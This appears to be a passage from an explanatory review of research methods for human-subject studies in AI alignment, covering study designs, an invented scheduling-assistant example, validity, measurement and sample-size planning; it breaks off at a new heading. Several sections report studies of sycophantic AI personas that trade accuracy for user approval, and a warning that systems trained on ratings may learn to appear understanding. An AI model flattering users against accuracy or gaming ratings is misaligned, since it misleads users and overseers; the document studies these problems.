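# Methodological rigour of human-subject studies in AI alignment and human-AI interaction research

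## What human-subject studies in alignment research test

A human-subject study collects data from people who use, judge or rate a system. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers run such studies to find out whether a system does what people want, and whether people can tell when it does not. Many claims that an AI system is aligned or trustworthy are based on these studies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that their definitions of alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. *The cognitive science of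 AI alignment* (2026) says that an aligned system should act consistently with human values even when nobody monitors it. Readers of a study that uses the word "aligned" therefore have to find out whose intentions the researchers had in mind and how they tried to observe them.

### Why people serve as the measuring instrument

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. Researchers can instead ask people, case by case, whether one action is better than another, and train a model on the answers. These answers serve as measurements of human values, and they contain errors. The sources of error that Irving and Askell name include cognitive and ethical biases, lack of knowledge, and limits on how much a person can compute. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowledge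 of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system takes more computation than a person can manage.

These errors can pass from the data into the system. Irving and Askell warn that a model trained on human judgments may have no standard of truth apart from the answers people call best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as systematic error in a training signal in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, and as a harder problem when the model has more knowledge than its judges. Its example is a person rating code who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

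Researchers often replace human participants with fixed test questions or language models that simulate human reactions. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Across disciplines, respondents valued human research more than they practised it, and they named lack of time and money as the main obstacles. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study after losing a grant. That difference explains a fair part of why samples are small. Interviewees also doubted the quality of existing studies, and one governance researcher called trials of human-AI interaction "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a single conference, so their survey is better evidence of what this community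 thinks than of how good the studies are.

### Four kinds of study

In the most familiar kind of study, people use an assistant or a robot and then rate it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, reports how 63 people, mostly with a background in software engineering, assessed an AI system that helps with systematic literature reviews. Robotics has a longer record of such work. In *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts*, Fraune, Leite and colleagues (2022) write that reviewers in human-robot interaction often complain of a strong application coupled with a study design too weak to support any conclusion. The case for continuing such studies is that some effects exist only in the user. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that AI safety needs to study real interactions, including users' psychological and behavioural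 responses.

Raters who compare model outputs have a narrower task. They see two answers to the same question, say about a child's fever, and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to refine the model, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) examines which people do the judging, how developers combine their judgments, and how those judgments relate to what the people actually prefer. These questions matter because the model can learn from weaknesses that raters share. If raters reward flattery, for example, the model can learn sycophancy, the tendency to validate users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate.

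In oversight studies, people supervise a model on questions they cannot answer alone. These studies test methods of scalable oversight, which should let people judge the work of AI systems that know or can do more than they do. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. Participants judged claims about COVID-19 before and after, and their accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with the adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries and also found no gain from a single adviser. Accuracy was 51.25% before the advice and 48.75% after it.

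Other results are less favourable to structured help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) followed up the 2022 "sandwiching" experiment, in which people consulting a model did better than either people or the model alone. Neither opposing arguments nor guided research did better than simply consulting the model. The results may disagree partly because the studies used different comparisons. An adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is easier to beat than a model that people can consult freely.

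Uplift studies measure how AI affects people's performance by comparing participants who work on a task with an AI system to others who work without it. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, six of them on biology or biological risk. Samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues concede that the name "uplift" is slightly misleading, because access to AI did not improve performance in some of these studies.

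### An invented study with twelve participants

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new scheduling assistant is better aligned with its users than the one it replaces. Twelve participants each complete 20 trials with the older assistant, then 20 with the newer one, and they know which is which. On each trial, the participant receives a written goal, such as keeping Friday afternoon free, and accepts or corrects the calendar the assistant drafts. After all 40 trials, participants rate each assistant once, answering "How aligned was it with your goals?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

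| Participant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.50 |
| Newer assistant | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +0.75 |

Each version of the system or task that a study compares is a *condition*, and here there are two. Because every participant goes through both, this is a *within-subjects design*. In a *between-subjects design*, each participant would go through only one condition, so the team might recruit 24 people and give each assistant to 12 of them. A within-subjects design compares people with themselves, so a habitually generous rater such as participant 6 barely distorts the comparison, but whatever happens in the first condition can affect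 the second. A between-subjects design avoids this problem but usually needs more people, because generous and harsh raters may fall unevenly into the two groups.

*Random assignment* means that chance determines which condition each participant gets or, in a within-subjects study, which condition each participant starts with. If participants chose for themselves, enthusiasts for new technology might pick the newer assistant, and the team could not separate the assistant's merits from its users' enthusiasm. Groups assigned at random still differ, but only by chance, and statistical methods can account for chance differences. The invented team did not randomise the order of conditions; all twelve people began with the older assistant.

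The newer assistant scored 0.75 points higher. An *effect size* expresses how large a difference is, often in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their mean. This lets researchers compare results from different scales. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.00 for the older assistant and 0.75 for the newer. Dividing the difference by their combined value, 0.886, gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.85. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the twelve differences, 1.055, gives 0.71. Researchers report both as d, so readers may want to check which one a paper uses.

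Another twelve people would have produced a somewhat different mean. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true difference about 95% of the time. The team first divides the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of participants to get the standard error, 1.055/√12 = 0.305. For twelve participants, the team multiplies the standard error by 2.20, which gives an interval of 0.75 ± 0.67. This runs from 0.08 to 1.42, so the data are compatible with both a trivial advantage and a very large one.

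The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true average difference were zero. A paired t-test, the usual test for two ratings from the same people, gives p = 0.03 for the invented result. By convention, researchers call a result below 0.05 statistically significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for uplift studies, sets a limit of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which the invented result would not meet. A p-value is not the probability that the two assistants are equally good, and a high one does not establish that they are. The single adviser in the debate study on scientific discoveries had p = 1.0, so the data held no evidence of a change in accuracy. *Usable Is Not Enough* found no significant difference between more and less experienced users, and with the same caution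 describes this as an inability to detect a difference with 63 people. Statistical power is how likely a study is to detect a real effect.

### Four kinds of validity

The newer assistant may not be better aligned, even though the interval excludes zero and the p-value is below 0.05. Psychologists have examined such questions more closely since large replication efforts reproduced fewer than half of the findings they retested. They divide the problem into four parts, following the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts this division to AI.

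*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure reflects the concept it is meant to represent. The twelve participants rated perceived alignment, or how far they thought each assistant shared their goals. Aligned behaviour is what the assistant did with their calendars, and a friendlier tone could raise the ratings without improving any of the drafts. *Internal validity* concerns whether the assistants caused the difference or something else that differed between the conditions did. *External validity* is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and versions of the system. *Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the data support the existence of an effect and how precisely they estimate its size. Paskov and colleagues omit it because their interviewees described other difficulties, but a study with twelve participants has to address it.

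Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. With perfect random assignment, the team would know what caused the higher ratings, but the ratings might still be a poor measure of alignment.

The invented study has five common weaknesses. Its small sample threatens statistical conclusion validity, as the wide interval shows. The fixed order threatens internal validity because everyone had practised the task by trial 21, which benefited the newer assistant. Collecting ratings after 40 trials threatens construct validity because people rate what they remember, and their memories of the older assistant are more distant.

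The other two are harder to classify because each threatens more than one kind of validity. Without blinding, which means keeping participants unaware of which condition they are in, the word "new" may influence their ratings of the assistant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* classifies such expectations under construct validity, since the ratings then reflect something besides the assistant. They also threaten internal validity when, as here, they favour one condition. A ceiling effect occurs when many responses sit at the top of the scale and information is lost. Participants 6 and 12 gave the older assistant a 7, the highest score, so they could not rate the newer one higher. The same framework lists ceiling effects under internal validity, but they also belong under statistical conclusion validity, because they can hide a real difference or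 make it look smaller.

### Random error and bias

Random error scatters results above and below the true value, and adding participants reduces its effect. With the same spread of ratings, increasing the sample from 12 people to 48 would shrink the margin of error from 0.67 points to 0.31. Bias shifts results in one direction, and a larger sample does not correct it.

Suppose practice alone raised the second set of ratings by 0.5 points, so the true difference between the assistants was only 0.25. If the team repeated the study with the assistants in the same order and 1,200 people, and again found a difference of 0.75, the interval would run from 0.69 to 0.81. The estimate would look very precise, but the whole interval would be above the true difference.

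A small sample mainly adds random error, while the other four weaknesses can all introduce bias. Practice and the label "new" probably favoured the newer assistant, but the ceiling held its ratings down. Late ratings could have favoured either assistant, depending on which trials people remembered. These biases may not cancel out, so we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the true difference is larger or smaller than 0.75.

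## Stating the claim and choosing a measure that can test it

The team with the two scheduling assistants wants to write that the newer one "is better aligned". This could mean that participants say the newer assistant shares their values, that they prefer it, that they rely on it correctly, or that it does what they want more often. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own measure.

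| Claim about the newer assistant | Possible measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People say it shares their values | Agreement with a set of statements about how well it understands them and acts for them | Whether its drafts meet their goals |
| People prefer it | Share of participants who choose to keep it after trying both | Why they chose it, and whether it serves them better |
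| People rely on it correctly | Share of right drafts they accept and of wrong drafts they reject | How many drafts were wrong to begin with |
| It does what they want | Share of drafts that meet participants' goals, as judged by a checker who does not know which assistant wrote them | Whether people notice or like the difference, and how the assistant acts on other tasks |

The invented study collected ratings on a single question, which bear only on the first claim.

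### Reliance and behaviour need a right answer

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what the person does with its advice. Researchers often treat the two as one thing. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they disregard correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also uses a "switch rate", which is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it contradicts their first answer. The scheduling team could not calculate a switch rate because its participants saw the draft before making a plan of their own.

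Suppose that 16 of an assistant's 20 draft calendars are right. One participant accepts all 20 and ends up with 16 right calendars, having over-relied on the four wrong drafts. Another fixes the four wrong drafts but spoils four of the right ones, and also ends up with 16. The team can tell these participants apart only by scoring their responses to right and wrong drafts separately. Good reliance also doesn't show that the assistant is good. If half the drafts were wrong and participants rejected only those, their reliance would be perfect even though the assistant was poor.

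Measuring either reliance or behaviour requires someone to decide which drafts are right, which is sometimes impossible. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Drafts for routine office work can also be hard to judge. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) imagine an assistant that refuses a student's request for a thesis extension because its user has refused such requests before. The user would have granted this one because the student has had a family emergency, but a checker who compared the email with the user's past decisions would have marked the refusal as right.

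The scheduling study has a related flaw. The team assigned participants goals, such as keeping Friday afternoon free, and then asked how aligned the assistant was with "your goals". A draft that keeps Friday free shows only that the assistant follows an instruction. To learn whether it serves what people care about, the team would have to let participants write down their own goals, and the exceptions they would make, before seeing a draft.

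### A scale for perceived value alignment

Hegemann and colleagues built their scale because researchers measuring perceived alignment had been writing their own untested questions, as the invented team did, and nobody could compare the answers across studies. They define perceived value alignment as how closely a person who has interacted with an AI agent, and seen how it behaves, feels that its values, goals and preferences match their own. They measured perception because users cannot inspect a system's internal objectives, and what users perceive shapes how they deal with the system.

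The team extracted 1,429 items from 79 publications with questionnaires on related subjects, such as teamwork and shared understanding. It reworded the items to fit any system and removed duplicates and irrelevant items, which left 274. Seven experts rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the team kept the 106 items with an average rating above 2.5.

Each participant then saw one of six scenarios and rated their agreement with all 106 items. The scenarios showed an autonomous car, a household robot, a photo editor, a travel-planning chatbot, a care robot that enforced its purchaser's health goals against the will of the person in its care, and a chatbot that voiced harmful ideas. Of the 673 people recruited, 601 passed the checks and finished the questionnaire, although the paper's abstract gives 607. Hegemann and colleagues removed careless responses and analysed the remaining 518.

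Hegemann and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike and treats each group as the sign of one underlying perception. They settled on two factors. *Value understanding* is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user, and *value manifestation* is whether the system's actions and their outcomes reflect what matters to the user. Choosing the number of factors involved some judgement. One standard criterion suggested eight and another six, but they chose two because a plot of the factors' strength fell sharply after the second. The two-factor model fitted well in an independent sample of 259, once they had dropped two more items. The final scale has 13 items, eight for understanding and five for manifestation. Cronbach's alpha, an index of how consistently people answer items that belong together, was 0.890 for understanding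 and 0.905 for manifestation.

The split into two factors may come partly from the wording of the items. All eight understanding items are positive statements ("can put itself in my shoes") and all five manifestation items are negative ones ("led me away from what I wanted"), and people often respond differently to negative statements whatever their content. The scale originally had one positive manifestation item, but Hegemann and colleagues removed it because it fitted very badly in the second sample.

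Scores did change when behaviour visibly changed. In a test with 658 people, some saw a car wait for oncoming traffic and others saw one make a risky turn. In another pair of scenarios, a travel agent either planned a budget trip to London or mistook the destination for London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Manifestation scores differed by 0.81 standard deviations for the cars and 0.96 for the travel agents, and understanding scores differed by 0.24 and 0.45. Participants could see both failures, but an assistant that secretly shared a user's calendar with advertisers would lose no points until the user found out.

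The participants also never used any of these systems, although the definition is about interacting with an agent. They watched a video or read a chat, so they could not rephrase a request, object to an answer or suffer the consequences of a bad plan, and the goals at stake were not their own. Using scenarios does mean that everyone judges the same behaviour, so differences in ratings cannot come from differences in what the system did. But Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that longer, live use may involve influences that their scenarios missed. They recruited only English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom. No norms exist yet, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with scores for another system, condition or point in time.

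They suggest that developers might one day train systems on the scale, and warn that such a system "may learn to appear understanding rather than to understand". They therefore advise pairing the scale with behavioural measures. A smaller study shows why perceived and actual understanding should be measured separately. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then showed them what an AI had inferred about their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. But the AI's predictions of participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire agreed only moderately with their actual answers, overestimating how much they valued self-direction and underestimating how much they valued tradition.

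### Ratings that part from outcomes

Systems that agree with their users offer the clearest cases. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four personas. They told an objective persona to put accuracy before agreement, made two others sycophantic to different degrees, and gave a baseline no special instructions. On a benchmark in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the most sycophantic persona with 8.7%.

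Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one persona. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective persona than with any other. Ratings did not differ significantly between the baseline and the most sycophantic persona, even though their accuracy under pressure differed by 51 percentage points. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the personas, and another language model graded the final emails from 0 to 5. Quality hardly varied between personas, and the confidence intervals included differences from the baseline of at most about 0.2 points.

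These results do not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures and the ratings came from different tasks. The instructions also changed the personas' tone as well as how readily they agreed, so participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed. The ratings would still mislead a developer who used them to pick the most reliable persona.

A direct choice between systems has the same weakness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging assistant more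 often praised its objective advice. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic assistant reported slightly lower satisfaction with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though this measure is also a self-report. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a similar conflict, in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic models that worsened their judgment.

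#### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge what a system does for their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI on it. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

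Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Its later trial points towards a speed-up, but participation was selective. The original result therefore applies to early-2025 tools in projects the developers knew extremely well, and is weak evidence of how current tools affect their speed.

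The mistaken estimates are more relevant to choosing a measure. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks were fairly good, correlating at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Each developer completed a given task only once, under one condition, and so never saw how long it would have taken under the other. The timed result also rests on self-reports, because developers recorded their own hours for each task, though screen recordings allowed some checks. So two kinds of self-report from the same people, hours for each task and an overall estimate at the end, gave opposite answers about whether AI saved time. Memory may partly explain the difference. Effort may too, since some developers found work with AI less tiring, which could easily have made it feel faster. Economists and machine learning experts, who had done none of the work, predicted even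 larger time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The wording of the question also changes such estimates. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them self-selected. They gave a median of three times when asked how much faster AI made them, but medians between 1.4 and 2 times when asked in various ways how much more valuable their work had become. Speed and value can differ because a person can quickly build a dashboard that has little value, so the claim "AI makes our staff more productive" doesn't make clear which one the researcher measured.

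#### Raters who judge their own success

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, found a bias that could affect almost any rating of an assistant. They reanalysed two experiments in which people searched dangerous buildings with a simulated robot. The robot advised them whether to wear protective gear, and they were free to ignore the advice. The researchers had scripted the advice, so any difference in outcomes between people who worked with the same version of the robot came from their own decisions.

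Participants who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after Gurney and colleagues adjusted for the version of the robot and how often people followed its advice. Each additional correct choice was associated with a rating 0.126 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.100 points higher in the second. At that rate, a person who got ten more of the second experiment's 45 locations right would rate the robot one point higher, which is more than the 0.75-point difference between the two scheduling assistants. The results for ability and integrity were mixed. The analysis is correlational, so some other difference between successful and unsuccessful participants could explain the pattern. If people's own success does raise their ratings, the newer scheduling assistant had an unfair advantage, because its users had already practised the task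 for 20 trials and were probably getting more of it right.

#### Improvements that people did not notice

The reverse can also happen, where scores improve but users see no benefit. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel, and researchers usually test it in language models with multiple-choice questions about stories. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied techniques that raise these scores to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested the models in conversation. No technique brought a statistically significant improvement on mathematics, coding and document editing with simulated users. In counselling conversations, the best versions of GPT-4o improved slightly, from 7.37 to 7.58, on a combined score for qualities such as empathy and clarity.

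Gong and colleagues also had 100 people discuss a personal problem, such as academic pressure, and rank anonymous replies from different versions of one model. The rankings showed almost no agreement. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. Gong and colleagues think the improvements were mostly too subtle to notice, and that people also wanted different things from the conversation. Kendall's W cannot separate these explanations, because it would be near zero whether participants had no preferences or had strong preferences that cancelled out.

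### When the rating is the outcome

Researchers can reasonably defend using ratings when they want to know how people feel. If a hospital wants patients to feel comfortable with a care robot, it needs patients' own reports of their comfort, and no log of the robot's movements can replace them. The same holds for trust and perceived respect. Gong and colleagues followed this reasoning when they used human judges only for emotional support and similar tasks, and used measures such as correct answers for mathematics and tests passed for code.

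Raters can also be more discerning than the cases above suggest. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people about several kinds of support. Participants rated the sycophantic assistant 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 higher on recognition of their strengths, but reported no significant difference in practical advice and new perspectives. They could evidently feel supported without concluding that they had received better advice, a distinction that a single question about "alignment" would have obscured. METR also defends surveys because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work and can address questions that other methods cannot.

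The reply holds as long as the claim is about the feeling. A rating of respect can support the conclusion that participants felt more respected by the newer assistant, which is useful to know because people may abandon an accurate assistant that they find rude. The claim that the newer assistant is more respectful of its users' wishes is about behaviour and needs other evidence. Trust needs particular care because more trust is good only if the system deserves it, and researchers studying oversight may want people to trust a faulty system less. A sincere answer also doesn't establish what caused the feeling. If Gurney and colleagues are right, a participant who had a good day with the calendar may credit the assistant for it.

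### From the claim to the measure

The scheduling team can avoid most of these problems by making three decisions in order, before it recruits anyone.

Choosing a measure begins with writing the claim in full, including the people, the tasks and the comparison: "When office workers plan their week, the newer assistant's first drafts conflict with the workers' stated goals less often than the older assistant's do." This claim is narrower than "better aligned", and a reader can tell what would make it false.

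Next, the team names the observation that would refute the claim, which here is that the newer assistant's drafts break at least as many goals as the older one's. The team should also decide how large an improvement must be to matter. If the older assistant breaks a goal in 20% of drafts, a fall to 19% may not be worth announcing. The original claim of "better aligned" fails at this step because no result would have counted against it. If the ratings had gone down, the team could have pointed to better drafts, and if the drafts had got worse, it could have pointed to happier users.

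The team then chooses a measure that could produce the refuting observation. The 1-to-7 rating could not, because even if each assistant had broken a goal in 48 of its 240 drafts, participants might still have rated them 5.50 and 6.25 because of practice, a friendlier tone or the word "new". A checker who compares each first draft with the participant's goals, without knowing which assistant wrote it, would find that the two assistants broke goals equally often.

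Other claims need other measures, chosen in the same way. If the team wants to claim that users perceive the newer assistant as closer to their values, the scale by Hegemann and colleagues is the right measure, because equal or lower scores would refute the claim. For a claim about reliance, the team has to plant the same number of wrong drafts in both conditions and count how many the participants fail to catch. For a claim about preference, it can let participants choose which assistant to keep for another week, and accept that an even split would refute the claim. One study can test several of these claims, provided the team decides beforehand which of them to state in the title.

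## Deciding how many participants are needed

The scheduling team now has a falsifiable claim and must decide how many office workers to recruit. If it recruits too few, it may miss a real improvement. A less obvious danger is that it may report an improvement several times larger than the real one.

Researchers usually aim for statistical power of 80%, so they accept a one-in-five chance of missing an effect that exists. Power depends on the size of the effect as well as on the study, so the same study can be almost certain to detect a large difference and unlikely to detect a small one.

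### How the calculation works

One example is an effect of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen labelled medium (0.2 was small and 0.8 large). At the 5% level, a result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would fall below that threshold by chance, so power would be 50%. For 80% of estimates to reach the threshold, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 0.84 more.

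With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. Setting 2.8 × √(2/n) equal to 0.5 gives n = 63. The exact answer is one higher because researchers must estimate the standard deviation from their data. A between-subjects study therefore needs 64 people per group, or 128 in total. In a within-subjects study, each person supplies one difference score, and the standard error is 1/√n standard deviations of those differences. The same steps give 32 people, or 34 with the correction.

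| True effect (d) | Between subjects, people per group | Within subjects, people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 | 199 |
| 0.3 | 176 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 15 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The two columns also use different versions of d, since the within-subjects figures use the standard deviation of the paired differences. The two versions are equal when people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5. In the invented study the correlation was only 0.30, so detecting a difference of half an ordinary standard deviation would take about 46 people. At a correlation of 0.8, it would take 15.

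A within-subjects study with twelve participants has 80% power only for effects of at least 0.89 standard deviations of the paired differences. On the team's rating scale, that is 0.94 points, more than the 0.75-point difference the team observed. For a medium effect, the study's power is about 35%. If the team had split the participants into two groups of six, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations or more, which is over twice Cohen's benchmark for a large effect.

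A related figure is the smallest observed difference that can reach significance, which was 0.67 points in the invented study. Perugini, Gambarota and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values*, recommend calculating it when judging other people's studies that lack a power analysis, especially if the result was not significant. A reader who thinks no scheduling assistant could plausibly beat another by that much knows, before seeing any data, that this study could not have produced a believable positive result.

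### Choosing the effect to plan for

Free programs such as G\*Power calculate the required sample size in seconds, but the researcher has to supply an effect size. Many enter a medium one by default, usually f = 0.25. (Cohen's f is a counterpart of d for comparing several conditions, and 0.25 corresponds to d = 0.5 when there are two.) Three studies that made this assumption compared each participant's results across conditions. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of a conversational agent with a graphical interface, needed 24 people, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) needed 28 for its test of pointing with a mouse, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) needed 30. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which made the same assumption but divided people among six separate conditions, needed 318.

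A medium effect size is a convention, and the true effect may well be smaller. If it were 0.3 standard deviations of the paired differences, a paired comparison of two conditions with 28 people would have about 33% power. *AI Washing* calls the medium effect "conservative and reasonable" because directly comparable earlier work was limited, but that lack of evidence is also a reason to plan for a smaller effect.

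Researchers can instead plan for the smallest effect that would matter. In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens lists this first among ways to decide which effects are interesting. Choosing this effect requires no earlier data. If the scheduling team decides that a difference under half a point is too small to matter, it can divide 0.5 by the standard deviation of the differences, 1.055, and plan for an effect of 0.47, which requires 37 participants. The standard deviation is uncertain, however, because the team estimated it from twelve people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.79, so the number of participants needed could be anywhere from 20 to 103.

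The statisticians Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, object that the smallest worthwhile effect may be larger than the true effect. They also distrust estimates from pilot studies, because researchers tend to follow up the pilots that happened to look promising. They recommend taking a realistic effect size from the wider literature. When a team is deciding which assistant to buy, missing an effect too small to matter does no harm, so the smallest worthwhile effect is still a sensible target. But a significant result doesn't show that the effect is at least that large.

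*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a pilot more carefully. The researchers fitted a statistical model to data from 57 people, replaced the pilot's effects with values they considered plausible, and simulated studies with 100 to 500 participants. With 300 participants, power exceeded 80% for every effect they wanted to test. Simulation suits designs that standard formulas do not cover, such as those that collect many answers from each person, but the result still depends on the effects the researchers enter.

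Each additional comparison increases the number of participants needed. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) planned for 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.5, but tightened the significance level to 0.0125 to allow for several tests. This required about 78 participants per group, even with one-sided tests, which need fewer people. The researchers aimed for 100 per group to allow for exclusions and analysed data from 486 people.

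A study can also be large enough to support one claim but too small to support another. *Bloom* (2025) reports on a health-behaviour app with a language model. Its researchers did no power analysis beforehand, but afterwards calculated which effects their sample could have detected. The sample was large enough to detect participants' improvement over time, where effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.75, but too small to detect differences between versions of the app, where effects ranged from −0.22 to 0.23. The study therefore provides little evidence about the language model's contribution, which has to be judged by comparing versions.

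### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose the newer scheduling assistant really is better by 0.25 points and nothing biases the ratings. A study with twelve people would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. To be significant at this sample size, the estimated difference would usually have to exceed 0.67 points, so significant results would usually be at least two and a half times too large. About 3% of significant results would favour the older assistant.

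The estimates are correct on average when all of them are included. The distortion comes from looking only at the significant ones, as readers do when journals publish little else. Gelman and Carlin measure it with an *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect, and also calculate the share of significant results with the wrong sign. The first row of the table below is theirs, and the other rows use the same method.

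| Power | True effect, in standard errors | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.12 | about one in a million |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 17% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 3.7 | 4.5% |

Whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss an analysis of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research suggests that such differences are rarely more than about one percentage point. With a standard error of 3.3 points, only an observed difference above 6.5 points could be statistically significant. If the true difference were one point, a significant result would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.3 points, those figures would be 25-fold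 and about 40%.

Real data show a similar pattern. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* compared small subsamples with a full dataset of brain recordings. With 30 people, average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full data. The paper measured effects as the share of variance explained, which is roughly proportional to the square of d when effects are small, so a fivefold inflation means that d slightly more than doubles.

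Some researchers reason that if an effect is statistically significant in a small study, it must be strong to have shown up under such poor conditions. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains why this is a fallacy. Chance and measurement error can make a weak effect reach significance, and when they do, the study overestimates the effect's size.

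Statisticians disagree about whether exaggeration ratios should be a routine tool. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and others, recommends critical effect sizes or bias-adjusted estimates instead. Gelman defends the calculations in a reply that Lakens added to his post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025), and says that almost every study should begin with some analysis of its design. Both sides accept that selecting results for significance inflates the estimated effects. For someone reading a single paper, the critical effect size is easier to use because it requires no guess about the true effect, but the exaggeration ratio gives a better sense of how large the overestimate could be.

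### People, trials and questions

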